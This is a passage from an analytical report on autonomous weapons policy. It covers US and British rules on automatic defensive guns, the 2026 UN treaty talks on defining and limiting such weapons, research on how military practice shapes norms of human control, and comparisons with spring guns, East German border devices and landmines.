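The drafters' reasons are less clear. Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, an official news article, attributes the revision to advances in technology and changes in the department and the security environment, and says the core of the directive is unchanged. The department also had administrative reasons for the revision. The 2012 text was due to expire in November 2022 unless the department renewed or recertified it. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* noted that one of the posts the directive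 relied on no longer existed, though it saw no need for a broad rewrite.

None of this explains why the department added the new clauses. The department may have expected to own more uncrewed vehicles and wanted to defend them without a senior review each time. If so, the drafters extended the exemption for convenience, and the good reputation of ship guns need not have influenced them. Drafting notes that cited the Phalanx or Aegis as a reason for the extension would be much stronger evidence that it did.

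### The British answer of 2014

Britain's position rests on much less text than the American one. In a 2014 answer to Parliament, the defence minister Lord Astor said that a person must authorise weapons release and that the Phalanx was an exception for target acquisition, the step in which a weapon finds and fixes on a target.

The American exemption goes further because it covers both selecting and engaging a target, and requires only a supervisor who can intervene. If British sailors actually approved each burst, their Phalanx would not need this exemption under the American rules. But if switching on automatic mode counted as authorisation, the two countries had the same practice and only described it differently.

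The answer suggests that a minister could mention automated target acquisition in public without expecting much trouble, but it is weak evidence of a rule. It set up no review and no conditions of place or duration, and a later minister could describe the policy differently without amending a text. In the American directive, by contrast, anyone can find changes in the wording by comparing the versions.

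British definitions made the position even harder to determine. Military doctrine then set such a high threshold for "autonomous" that a promise never to use autonomous weapons would not have required the Royal Navy to give anything up.

### The position in December 2026

Several American changes were under way by late 2026, and most of them concern procurement and organisation.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Effect on who decides to fire |
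|---|---|---|
| New version of Directive 3000.09 | Ordered in June; no new text appears to be public | Unknown until the text appears |
| Counter-drone guidance | Issued in September, updated in November | None reported; faster approvals before use |
| Autonomous Warfare Command | Planned, with first operations due by October 2027 | None so far |
| Senate committee's draft law | Approved by the committee in June | Would require that a person can supervise and stop the weapon |

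The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days from 5 June, until 3 September, to update the directive. The Pentagon must then review it every year, whereas the 2012 text allowed five years between renewals. If no new version has taken effect, the 2023 exemptions still apply. The memorandum also provides for a classified annex, so part of the new policy on military AI may never become public.

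The memorandum does not itself change any exemption. Its call for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" could lead to a shorter senior review or to wider exemptions. It also requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A system would meet that definition if a supervisor could veto its shots, even if no one had to approve them. In a letter that month, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, asked how the new directive would prevent autonomous weapons from firing on American troops, and questioned whether 90 days allowed enough analysis of the risk.

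The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill would write both the senior review and the human-judgement standard into law. According to the Arms Control Association, weapons would have to allow supervision and manual control, and keep records of how they selected targets. A person on the loop would become the legal minimum, whereas the present directive lets senior officials approve an autonomous weapon that nobody supervises. The bill would also set up a register of failures and near misses. If the register included engagements that supervisors had stopped in time, it could provide a count of them, which accident inquiries lack. But a committee draft has no legal force, and this one also urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

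The counter-drone guidance is set out in memos from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) describes one dated 28 September that the Pentagon released on 2 October. The memo aims to reduce delays in safety reviews and radio-frequency approvals. It also orders a single approval process for software, to cut the wait for tested systems from months to days or weeks.

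These shortcuts matter most for exempt weapons, because they face only the ordinary checks. A supervised interceptor that guards a base against attack already skips senior review, and the memo now speeds up its remaining checks. But some of the drones over American bases may be there to watch. A jammer aimed at them is exempt because it is non-lethal and targets equipment. An automatic gun meant to shoot them down might not be exempt, because a drone that is only filming is unlikely to count as a time-critical attack. Neither memo is reported to have removed the condition about time-critical attacks.

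Under an updated memo of 5 November, officials who delay or refuse a request to use counter-drone weapons must record the decision as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the Pentagon's counter-drone task force, according to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. The corrected copy also sends completed legal reviews through the task force's legal adviser. These changes give officials a reason to approve a base's request, but, as reported, they do not let a machine fire where a person previously had to approve the shot. The task force will also collect hazard assessments, but the reported instructions do not require a matching record when permission is granted by mistake, for example if another laser hit a government drone.

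Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September. Oliverio (2026), in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*, presents it as a response to a procurement system that cannot keep up with new technology. Each service would also set up a component command, Myers and Tucker (2026) reported in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*. A memo of 30 November set deadlines of 7 January 2027 for nominating a commander and 1 October 2027 for initial operations, according to Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. Congress must authorise a command of this kind, but according to the memo, the defence secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress passes no law.

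The command's approved mission is to build and sustain affordable uncrewed weapons in large numbers, which does not change who makes the decision to fire. The command might gain influence over that decision later. The Senate draft would make a similar command responsible for doctrine, which can determine when crews use an automatic mode. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reported in July that Hegseth had already created a single manager for uncrewed offensive and defensive systems. A single office would make it easier to reuse an interceptor's targeting software in an attack drone, but a drone that selected its own targets would still need senior review under the 2023 text.

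## Treaty negotiations

States have discussed an international rule on autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that bans or restricts particular kinds of weapon. Decisions there require consensus, so any party can block a new rule.

In 2023 the parties asked a group of government experts to draft "elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be legally binding. Many of the states already owned automatic air defences, which made it harder to agree on a definition of an autonomous weapon. A broad definition would cover those systems, while a narrow one might leave out newer weapons that choose targets in much the same way.

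Much of the record consists of transcripts that the United Nations makes with speech recognition, often from an interpreter's English, so quotations from speeches may differ slightly from what the delegates said.

### Why campaigners accepted ship guns

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots said in 2020 that Iron Dome and the Phalanx seemed to fall within meaningful human control. This concession depends on the reasons the campaign gave, including tight operating parameters and a focus on munitions. It therefore does not cover the Phalanx's mode for firing at small boats, which does not fit those reasons.

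Campaigners also had a practical reason not to seek a ban on such weapons, whether or not it influenced them. A treaty banning automated air defences would have required dozens of governments to give up weapons that protect their own crews and towns.

Bode and Watts object that participants in the treaty debate focus mostly on future technology and treat air defence as unproblematic, because they assume that strict limits on its use amount to meaningful human control. Bode and Watts want states to disclose how crews actually use these systems, so that negotiators can examine the practice before writing a standard. The Tornado shootdown supports their objection, because Patriot's broad criteria show that a defensive weapon does not always have tight parameters.

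### The Red Cross's limits applied to three weapons

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, set out a more detailed position in 2021. It called for bans on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed limits on the type of target and on the duration, area and scale of use. It also suggested using them only where no civilians are present, and wanted people to supervise them and be able to switch them off in time.

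The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed treaty language for two of these ideas. One clause would ban autonomous weapons triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, wording that matches the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. The other would limit the targets of the remaining autonomous weapons to military objectives "by nature", such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships.

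The ICRC's reason for the second clause is that some objects are military targets only for a time. A warship remains a military target, but a civilian bus is one only while it carries soldiers. A weapon that struck the bus an hour after they got off would hit a civilian object.

The table applies the limits from both documents to a ship's gun, a border gun and a loitering munition.

| Limit | Phalanx in automatic mode | Border gun in automatic mode | Harpy |
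|---|---|---|---|
| No people as targets | Met | Failed | Met, although a radar may have a crew |
| Military objectives by nature | Met for missiles; doubtful for small boats | Failed | Met for military radars |
| Short duration and small area | Small area; the crew decides how long | Small area; could stay on for months | Up to nine hours, possibly far away |
| No civilians present | Often met at sea, but not under an air route | Arguable in the Korean demilitarised zone; failed in a town | The crew cannot check after launch |
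| Supervision and timely shutdown | Override available, with little time to use it | Depends on the setting | Only with a datalink |

The border gun clearly fails, even though it is fixed and guards against intruders. The ICRC doubts that any weapon could reliably spare people who are wounded or surrendering. Samsung's software could reportedly recognise raised hands, but that would not help someone too badly wounded to raise them. The ICRC also warns that police and border forces might adopt such weapons outside armed conflict, where human rights law allows force only as a last resort.

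Although Harpy often strikes first and far from its user, it passes both target tests, and more clearly than a Phalanx firing at small boats. A speedboat is not a military object by nature, and the Phalanx's checks of course and speed cannot show who is aboard. Harpy's restriction to radars also makes its long flight somewhat less dangerous, because a military radar is still a military target nine hours later, although civilians may have moved close to it by then.

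The ICRC's limits include the restrictions on place, target and duration that made ship guns acceptable, but they do not require the other side to attack first. A state could accept all of them and still use autonomous weapons to start a battle.

The ICRC suggested limiting the use of autonomous weapons to, for example, places where no civilians are present. Applied strictly, that limit would rule out Iron Dome, one of the two systems that campaigners had named as acceptable, because it protects towns, where civilians are almost always present. Since the ICRC offered the limit only as an example, a treaty could still set a different rule for missile defence.

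### Attempts to narrow the definition

A state can protect an existing weapon from new rules by keeping it outside the definition. In March 2025, Israel proposed that a weapon should meet the definition only if it "independently" does all three of identifying, selecting and engaging its targets. The United Nations' *2nd Meeting* (2025), a transcript of the debate, records Israel's example of homing missiles that people launch towards a specific target. The delegate said such munitions "exist for decades and raise no real issue of autonomy".

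This is a good argument for leaving out homing missiles, because a person has already chosen the target, but it does not apply to a Phalanx in automatic mode, which selects targets itself. But Israel also wanted the word "independently" to separate autonomous weapons from automated ones, and governments could call a ship's gun automated because it follows fixed criteria. Israel did not mention its own air defences in that speech, so we can only infer that the wording would have helped to exclude them.

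Requiring the machine to identify targets could have had a similar effect. The ICRC told the same meeting that it understood "identify" as drawing up a general target profile and "select" as matching a particular object to that profile. On this reading, people identify the Phalanx's targets when they set its speed limits, and they identify Harpy's targets when they load its list of frequencies. A definition that required the machine to both identify and select targets would have excluded both weapons. The ICRC asked the states that favoured such a definition what they meant by "identify" and which systems they wanted to exclude.

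Germany suggested covering only weapons that allow no "further" human intervention after activation, and described such a weapon as "completely removed from human control". A Phalanx would fall outside that definition because a sailor can override it, even with only four seconds to do so. Germany later joined the states that considered the group's text a sufficient basis for negotiations, although the text did not include this restriction.

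South Africa made a proposal in August 2026 that might have accidentally excluded defensive guns from the rules. Its delegate wanted the definition of covered weapons to refer to those that can "positively identify" a target, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the transcript of the opening day of the final session. The aim was to make the weapons more reliable and users more accountable. But a gun that checks only course and speed does not positively identify anything, so the definition could have left out the least discriminating weapons.

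States also disagreed about the word "lethal". Israel wanted to keep it and was wary of defining it, while Sierra Leone and others wanted to delete it because the law of armed conflict also protects people from injury and objects from damage. If "lethal" meant built to kill people, a gun aimed at missiles would not count as lethal.

*Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), the 18 December draft by the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, rejected most of these grounds for exempting a weapon. It covers any weapon that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention, even if an operator set the target parameters and even if the weapon only damages objects. Both the Phalanx and Harpy fit that description. The draft names no existing weapon and contains no exception for defence, but it allows for the "possible exclusion of certain types of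 systems" later.

The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, explained the definition on 4 September 2026, the last day of the talks. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair said that it depends on what a system can do, not on its purpose or "primary function". The group had considered proposals based on purpose and function but had not adopted them. The chair did not say who had made the proposals or which weapons they were meant to exclude, but a definition based on purpose would have been the obvious way to exclude defensive systems.

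A definition based on capability would also cover weapons whose autonomous setting is switched off. A Phalanx would count as autonomous even while a sailor fired it by hand. South Korea's Super aEgis II would count even if its owners only ever used the setting that requires a password to fire, because the gun can also fire without one. If states also adopted the ICRC's ban on targeting people, companies could not lawfully develop a gun with that capability, whatever setting customers promised to use. The old dispute over whether Samsung's SGR-A1 could fire by itself would then have legal consequences.

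The chair also distinguished between a specific group of targets and a whole class. A weapon may fall outside the definition if personnel choose the particular formation it attacks, but the definition covers it if they choose only a class of targets and the machine decides which members to attack. The American directive made much the same distinction in 2023.

These explanations are not treaty law. Turkey stated at the same meeting that the definition was descriptive and left room for later understandings. States could still add an exception for defensive systems when they draft the instrument.

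### Arguments against new prohibitions

Russia agreed to the expert group's report but continued to oppose new restrictions. At a meeting later in September to prepare for the convention's Seventh Review Conference, its delegate said there were no "convincing arguments" for additional limits or bans and that the weapons had "big advantages" in reducing harm. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of the meeting, also records Russia's view that human control matters but that each state should decide what form it takes. Under that view, a navy could treat an officer's decision to switch on automatic mode as sufficient control.

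Russia did not name any weapon when it claimed these advantages. A ship's gun would be an easy example, since it can save a crew by destroying a missile with nobody aboard, but that benefit would not justify leaving weapons that target people unrestricted.

Turkey came closer to a defensive argument. On the last day of the expert talks, it said that the requirements for human control did not rule out autonomous functions that a person had authorised beforehand, "including for self-protection and navigation". It also did not want the text read as requiring constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. Authorising functions beforehand closely resembles what Aegis crews do when they enter firing rules in advance. But the argument would permit more than missile defence, because a person can also authorise a loitering munition to search an area for targets.

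States that want binding rules have similar concerns. In August 2026, the African Group called for both prohibitions and restrictions, but said these should not constrain lawful technologies that states need for "legitimate security and defence". That phrase could cover most of what armed forces buy, so the group was not specifically defending ship guns.

Britain emphasized legal responsibility, telling the same meeting that the human, not the system, exercises judgment. The British delegate said that states use controls to ensure their weapons comply with the law, and that the group still had to decide how people would exercise that control. This position would be compatible with either a captain setting the rules and a computer firing the gun or a rule that a sailor must approve every shot, so it does little to clarify Britain's earlier answer about the Phalanx.

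The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules even though neither of the ICRC's two proposed clauses would stop a ship from firing automatically at a missile. The desire to keep missile defences therefore does not fully explain their opposition to a treaty. They may have feared that negotiators would tighten the limits later, or wanted to keep other weapons available. Russia's stated reason was that existing law is sufficient, an argument that applies to both attack and defence.

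### Defensive weapons as a model for limits

Defensive weapons also show supporters of regulation that armed forces can use automatic fire within limits. Under the December draft, states should restrict the types of target, duration, area and number of engagements for a weapon operating by itself. They should also make sure that people can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it can destroy or disable itself. A Phalanx crew could comply by using automatic mode only during an attack, within the gun's short range.

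The measure in the draft that most resembled static defence would have kept autonomous weapons within "a defined perimeter" and restricted them to "military objects". These limits would have suited a ship or base well, but would have required Harpy's users to define a search area. According to the ICRC, the draft no longer included the restriction on targets by August 2026. The ICRC thought this seriously weakened the text, because many of the remaining provisions repeated existing law.

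The change also affects the defensive gun's value as a precedent. The draft still directs states to limit the types of target, but without that measure it does not specify which types are acceptable. A government could cite the Phalanx as proof that automatic weapons can operate safely within limits and then choose a much wider class of targets for another weapon.

Austria complained in September that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs, but it still considered the agreed report a solid basis for negotiations. The text was not yet public when the group adopted the report, according to Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

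The draft's standard for human control is equally open to interpretation. It calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" but does not specify how much time a supervisor needs or whether a veto is enough. Bode and Watts warned in 2021 that the everyday use of air defences could undercut a formal standard by making a very small human role seem appropriate. Governments can use the word "context" to defend such a role, citing four decades of supervised automatic fire as the accepted practice for fast attacks. Critics can reply that a weapon that circles for hours operates in a different context.

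The draft's other rules would also apply to defensive weapons. In the law of armed conflict, "attack" covers defensive as well as offensive violence, so the ban on weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit in an attack would apply to a ship's gun too. Under the draft, states should also review significant changes to how existing autonomous weapons select and engage targets. If a navy gave its gun a new mode for engaging small boats, lawyers would have to review the change, even if the gun still only defended the ship.

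### The Seventh Review Conference

The convention's parties met from 16 November 2026 to decide what to do with the experts' report. Supporters of a treaty wanted a mandate to negotiate binding rules. The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that the talks ended after 4 a.m. on 21 November, and that Russian objections to the rules of procedure had forced some formal meetings to be cancelled.

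According to the legal news site Jurist, the conference told the expert group to "elaborate" an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide whether it is binding only at the end of the drafting. The conference did not adopt a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, and its president, Julien Thöni, said that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" (The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). Thöni expected the work to establish which weapons the law already forbids and which ones states could regulate, so it is still undecided where defensive systems belong.

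Published counts of support measure different things.

| States | What the count measures |
|---|---|
| 130 | General support for a binding instrument, recorded since the campaign's monitoring began |
| 98 | States supporting a binding instrument or open to negotiating one, counted midway through the conference |
| 76 | Readiness to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, as of early September |

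*Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (Automated Decision Research, 2026) counts 76 states as ready to negotiate on the text and 130 as supporting binding rules. Of the 76, 70 are parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), or 55% of its 128 parties. The 130 must include countries outside the convention, because at least three of its parties oppose binding rules. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* describes all 98 as supporters in its headline, but Jurist's description of the group includes states that are only open to negotiating.

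Under the consensus rule, a single state could block a binding protocol in 2028 despite these majorities, just as opponents blocked the negotiating mandate in 2026. The Express Tribune reports that some observers and former military officials want states to be ready to move the talks outside the UN framework. A separate treaty could have stricter rules on automatic fire, but it would not bind the states that refused to join, which might include several of the largest makers of these weapons.

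## Research on how practice changes norms

Some scholars think that crews set a standard for automatic weapons by continuing to use them while diplomats negotiate a text. Bode and Huelss (2018) set out the theory in *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations*. Most earlier research on norms between states studied public debate, in which campaigners persuade governments, governments negotiate, and a treaty records the result. On that model, a standard for automatic fire would come out of meetings like those in Geneva. Bode and Huelss accept that norms can form this way, but argue that they also form through practices, meaning the regular ways in which armed forces develop, test, train for and use a weapon.

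### How a way of working could become a standard

Bode and Huelss distinguish fundamental norms, which concern what is morally or legally right, from procedural norms, which concern what works inside an organisation. Respect for human rights is a fundamental norm, while efficiency and obedience to orders are procedural ones. Bode and Huelss think procedural norms can also shape fundamental ones, although researchers usually assume that procedures put fundamental norms into effect.

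Suppose a navy starts using an automatic mode because its crews cannot respond fast enough, and builds its training around it. Ten years later its officers have never worked any other way, and anyone who wants a person to approve each shot has to explain why. The navy now treats the level of human control it once accepted for speed as normal, and its diplomats may defend that level as proper, although nobody has ever had to argue for it.

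People most easily come to see a useful practice as right when the two overlap, as they do when a weapon protects a country's own troops. Bode and Huelss's main example is American drone strikes, which they say set a precedent for killing suspected terrorists abroad. They cite a 2013 poll in which 75% of American voters approved of such strikes. Drone strikes are an imperfect model for ship guns, because politicians defended the strikes openly, critics attacked them for years, and a person controlled the drone.

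The article proposes a mechanism and a programme of research but does not test the mechanism on a set of cases. It also acknowledges that procedural norms can work against automation. Armed forces are organised around control, and the US military cancelled several autonomous weapon programmes after spending heavily on them. An analyst quoted in the article saw "a cultural disinclination to turn attack decisions over to software algorithms". If practice creates norms, Aegis crews who reserved fully automatic fire for defence against anti-ship cruise missiles were creating a restrictive norm. The theory explains how a standard could form without debate, but does not predict whether it will be strict or lax.

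Such a norm is also easier to establish than customary international law, the unwritten law that arises from state practice. Bode (2023), in *Contesting Use of Force Norms Through Technological Practices*, explains that customary law requires widespread, uniform conduct and a stated belief that a legal rule applies. Much of the conduct Bode studies is hidden and varies between states. The lower threshold lets researchers study changes that armed forces never announce, but it also makes it harder to tell when a norm exists, because researchers have to infer from conduct what officers consider appropriate, without the official statements that lawyers can collect for customary law.

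### The argument about air defence

Bode and Watts applied this theory to air defence in 2021, using their catalogue of 28 systems and several accidents. Their argument has four premises:

- armed forces moved tasks from people to machines in small steps;
- supervisors formally kept the final decision but often could not use it in a meaningful way;
- armed forces treated this reduced role as adequate;
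- the resulting unspoken standard weakens the one that states are trying to write in treaty talks.

The small steps are easy to see over several decades. American naval gunners in the Second World War kept an aircraft in their crosshairs by hand, while the gunsight corrected for how far it would move before the shells arrived. By 1980 the Phalanx could carry out the whole engagement. Individual weapons fit the premise less well. The navy bought the Phalanx to respond automatically, and Patriot already had an automatic mode when the army fielded it, though its crews' readiness to use that mode changed gradually. Small steps are supposed to explain the lack of debate, because no single upgrade looked worth arguing about. But the navy had an obvious occasion for debate when it bought a fully automatic gun, and apparently did not hold one.

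The accidents support the premise about supervisors for some engagements. Bode and Watts quote Hawley's remark that an army can meet its requirement for human control with little more than "a warm body" at the control station. They sensibly limit their conclusion to specific targeting decisions, because the time a crew has to judge a missile varies widely.

Nathan Wood, of Hamburg University of Technology, argues that operational limits and target parameters set in advance can keep responsibility and control clear even when nobody oversees the attack. On this view, a captain who restricts a gun to fast, low-flying targets for ten minutes controls it, even if no sailor can stop it.

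Wood's argument then depends on how well people set the limits. Bode, Huelss and colleagues (2023), in *Prospects for the Global Governance of Autonomous Weapons*, explain why designers may set them broadly. A target profile is the set of sensor readings the weapon treats as a target. A broad profile misses fewer real threats but includes objects nobody meant to attack, as Patriot's did in 2003. Wood's argument is therefore stronger for a weapon like Harpy, whose targets transmit on known military frequencies, than for Patriot, even though Harpy may have no supervisor.

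### Whether armed forces accepted the reduced role

Bode and Watts infer acceptance from conduct. Armed forces kept adding automation without asking whether it was appropriate, although specialists had for years described the problems of supervising these machines. But an armed force may keep using a system because it has no alternative, or may discuss its doubts in secret. Outsiders struggle to distinguish these cases from acceptance. According to Ruigrok, Bode cannot observe military exercises directly, especially in Russia and China, and relies on informal conversations, public documents and comparisons with similar civilian technology.

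The way armed forces assign blame is better evidence of what they expect from supervisors. An army board recommended a reprimand for the Patriot director in 2003, which makes sense only if the army still expected a supervisor to stop a mistaken engagement. Bode and Watts regard the focus on human error as a way to avoid questioning the machine, and they may be right. But an army that had knowingly accepted a supervisor in name only would have had less reason to punish one. The army seems to have formally kept a demanding standard while putting crews in conditions where they could rarely meet it.

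Bode and Watts also cite a 1987 American law that requires an "affirmative human decision" before certain missile defences may fire. They argue that the army interpreted this requirement minimally for Patriot. This example is doubtful because the provision concerned strategic defences against missiles in their boost and post-boost phases, soon after launch, whereas Patriot intercepts missiles near the end of their flight. Congress passed the provision during the dispute over President Reagan's planned shield against Soviet nuclear missiles.

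The law is more useful as evidence against a general acceptance of automatic fire. Seven years after the Phalanx entered service, Congress required a human decision for another defence against very fast missiles. Congress was probably more concerned about the consequences of a mistake than the precedent of a ship's gun, since a false alarm in a strategic system could have contributed to a nuclear war.

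In 2025 Bode added that nobody had intended the norm and that it had built up over decades as various states designed and used their weapons. Bode also sees the norm in software that suggests targets to commanders, where a person still decides whether to attack but may have little time to question the suggestion.

On a ship, officers have to decide before the enemy's missile arrives, whereas an army choosing targets from a database can often take longer. If the army's officers still accept hurried approval, an immediate threat to their lives cannot be the whole reason. They may have carried over a habit from air defence, as Bode's account would suggest, or they may want to attack more targets.

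### The effect on treaty talks

In *Practice-Based and Public-Deliberative Normativity*, Bode (2023) examined how this unspoken standard affected the expert talks in Geneva. Participants ignored it, distanced themselves from it or approved of it, but did not scrutinise it. Some states treated autonomous weapons purely as a future problem, while others presented existing weapons as what Bode calls a "gold standard" of direct human control.

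Praise of this kind is direct evidence that some states use existing weapons as a precedent. Silence is much weaker evidence, because a delegate who never mentions air defence may just consider it a separate subject. The talks have also changed since Bode's analysis, and the definition in the experts' draft of December 2025 covers ship guns despite their decades of use.

Bode describes two ways in which practice could still weaken the law. States may gradually interpret the existing law differently, or the law may stay the same but lose importance while armed forces follow their own standard.

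If use sets the standard, armed forces can also raise it by changing how they use their weapons. Bode advises them to specify each person's role in the process, such as correcting the machine, stopping it in an emergency, slowing the decision down or remaining accountable for it. The sailor at the Phalanx panel can stop the gun in an emergency, but cannot slow the decision much without defeating the gun's purpose. According to SIPRI (2025), the AutoPractices research project was due to finish an operational toolkit by December 2025.

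### Explanations that need no norm

Faster threats may explain why armed forces adopted automatic fire in some cases, but not in all of them. If speed were the only reason, automatic fire would appear where attacks are fast and recede when the threat does. Ship guns fit this pattern well, and so does the decision to restrict Patriot in April 2003, when Iraq was no longer firing missiles that Patriot needed to stop. Harpy and the Super aEgis II border gun do not fit, because neither was built for targets too fast for a human operator. Rivalry may explain some of the weapons that speed does not. Bode and Huelss themselves note the pressure not to fall behind allies and adversaries, and a government can give in to that pressure even if it dislikes the weapon.

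Loitering munitions had technical origins separate from those of ship guns, and most later models went back to requiring human approval. Both facts also count against the idea that a norm spread from ship guns, but they don't show whether the guns' good reputation made officials more relaxed about Harpy.

Some states would probably have resisted limits in any case. Bode and colleagues describe China, Russia and the United States as sceptical of global regulation, although China supports a ban on weapons that it defines very narrowly. According to a summary on CORDIS, the European Commission's service for publishing research results, Bode's project linked Russia's position to a pursuit of status and the American one to popular stories about AI, while China's ambiguously reflected the views of different groups in its society. None of these motives depends on experience with air defence. The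 three states also stayed out of the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, long before the talks on autonomous weapons began.

Owning automated air defences does not determine whether a government supports a binding treaty either. SIPRI counted 89 owners in 2017, and 130 states now support a treaty. With about 195 states in total, at least 24 must both own such defences and support a treaty (130 + 89 − 195). This overlap is only a weak test of the norm, because a government can support a treaty while expecting to keep its ship guns.

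### What would show influence

It is hard to test whether a norm arose unintentionally. If nobody meant to set a precedent, the lack of documents citing one is not strong evidence that no norm formed, so researchers would also have to look for other signs of it.

| Kind of evidence | A convincing example | What is public so far |
|---|---|---|
| Documents that cite the precedent | A legal review that justifies an attack weapon by comparing it to a ship's gun | Diplomats' praise of existing systems; no such review |
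| The same people or procedures | Air defence officers who reuse their firing rules for attack drones | Patriot took its firing logic from Safeguard, but both are defences |
| A change of standard after adoption | An armed force that drops required approval for other weapons after years with automatic guns | The United States widened its defensive exemption in 2023, but only for defence |

Evidence that automatic guns changed the standard for human approval would be most convincing if the standard changed for a weapon that does not face fast attacks, because the need to react quickly could not explain that change. Researchers would also need a comparison, such as between an armed force that bought automatic guns and a similar one that never did. If both forces dropped the approval step for attack drones at about the same time, the guns probably had little to do with it.

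### Spring guns

Comparison with other automatic defences gives a more practical test, because long use has not always led to acceptance. A spring gun is a firearm that an intruder sets off by touching a wire. English landowners used them against poachers and thieves, and the courts at first tolerated this. In *Ilott v Wilkes* (1820), a man who went into a wood to gather nuts could not recover damages, because he knew the owner had set spring guns there.

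Opinion then turned against the guns. In 1825 a 19-year-old climbed into a walled garden to fetch a stray peahen, and a spring gun wounded him in the leg. The tenant had set it to protect his tulips and had posted no warning notice. The court found for the injured man in *Bird v Holbrook* (1828). Parliament had already banned most spring guns in 1827, with an exception for guns set inside a house at night to protect it. Like the American exemption of 2012, this permitted an automatic weapon in one place for one defensive purpose.

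The best-known American case is *Katko v Briney*, which the Supreme Court of Iowa decided in 1971. After repeated break-ins at an empty farmhouse, the owners wired a shotgun to a bedroom door. The shotgun badly injured the leg of Marvin Katko, who had entered to steal old bottles and jars. A jury awarded Katko $30,000, and the court upheld the award even though he was a thief. The court relied on the principle that owners may not use a device to do what they could not lawfully do in person.

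These cases concern property and personal injury, so they do not govern navies at war, but their principle is a useful comparison. By analogy, a gun may fire automatically at an incoming missile because a sailor may shoot at one, but neither may shoot at an airliner. The test is whom the device actually hits, not whom its owner expected it to hit, so Patriot's broad criteria would not excuse shooting down a Tornado.

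### East Germany's border devices

From the early 1970s East Germany mounted tens of thousands of SM-70s on the fence along its border with West Germany. Each was a small explosive charge in a metal cone that fired steel fragments along the fence when somebody touched a trip wire. The government denied they existed until Michael Gartenschläger, who had left for West Germany, removed two of them in 1976 and gave one to the magazine *Der Spiegel*. East German agents shot him dead when he went back for another.

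The fixed devices were used against people trying to leave, most of them unarmed civilians, and did not defend anyone from attack. East Germany announced in 1983 that it would remove them, and it finished in late 1984. The announcement came a few months after West German banks agreed to lend it a billion marks, and many people have connected the two. Border guards could still shoot people who tried to escape.

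East Germany therefore gave up automatic killing at the fence but still allowed guards to shoot people there. This suggests that the devices had become an embarrassment abroad, and it is poor evidence that the government had changed its mind about human control. After reunification, German courts convicted senior officials over deaths caused by guards as well as by mines, treating the shootings as unlawful even though a person had decided to fire.

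### Landmines and what set them apart from ship guns

Governments adopted a ban on anti-personnel mines in 1997, although armies had used them for most of the twentieth century and they should have been a strong case of practice creating acceptance. Campaigners had founded an international coalition against the mines in 1992. More than 160 states joined the Mine Ban Treaty. The United States asked for an exception for the Korean border, arguing that mines there helped deter an invasion, but the other negotiators refused.

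Bode suggests that the debate over mines can be understood as a debate about the lack of human control. The treaty only partly supports this view, as a comparison with weapons it does not ban shows.

| Weapon | Target | Who decides at the moment of firing | Time it stays active | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's close-in gun | Mainly missiles | The machine, with a supervisor | Minutes or hours | Accepted |
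| Spring gun | Any intruder | Nobody | Days or months | Mostly banned in England in 1827 |
| SM-70 | People crossing the border | Nobody | Years | Removed by the end of 1984 |
| Anti-personnel mine | Anyone who sets it off | Nobody | Often decades | Banned by the 1997 treaty |
| Mine fired by a soldier | People | The soldier | While the soldier is there | Allowed by the treaty |
| Anti-vehicle mine | Vehicles | Nobody | Often decades | Allowed by the treaty |

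The treaty bans only mines that target people and fire without a human decision. A soldier may fire a mine at people by remote control, but the same mine is illegal if a trip wire sets it off. Anti-vehicle mines also fire without a human decision, but the treaty does not ban them because they target vehicles.

How long a mine stays active seems to have mattered less to governments than whether it targets people or vehicles. The Mine Ban Treaty bans even anti-personnel mines that destroy themselves after a few hours or days, which the United States had wanted to keep. Civilian casualties were much of what made the campaign for the ban persuasive. According to *Landmine Monitor*, the campaign's annual survey, civilians have generally made up about four-fifths or more of the recorded casualties whose status is known. Anti-vehicle mines also kill civilians, for instance when a bus drives over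 one, but governments were less willing to give them up.

Ship guns avoided most of these objections. They fire mainly at objects with nobody aboard, they have a supervisor, and they have harmed few civilians. Armed forces also had better substitutes for mines and spring guns, since guards with rifles can watch a fence but sailors with rifles cannot shoot down a missile. The rejection of the other devices shows that long use is not enough to make people accept an automatic weapon aimed at human beings, and that a public campaign can overturn an established military practice within a few years. Because ship guns differ in these ways, it does not show that accepting them was a mistake.

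### Leaving the mine ban

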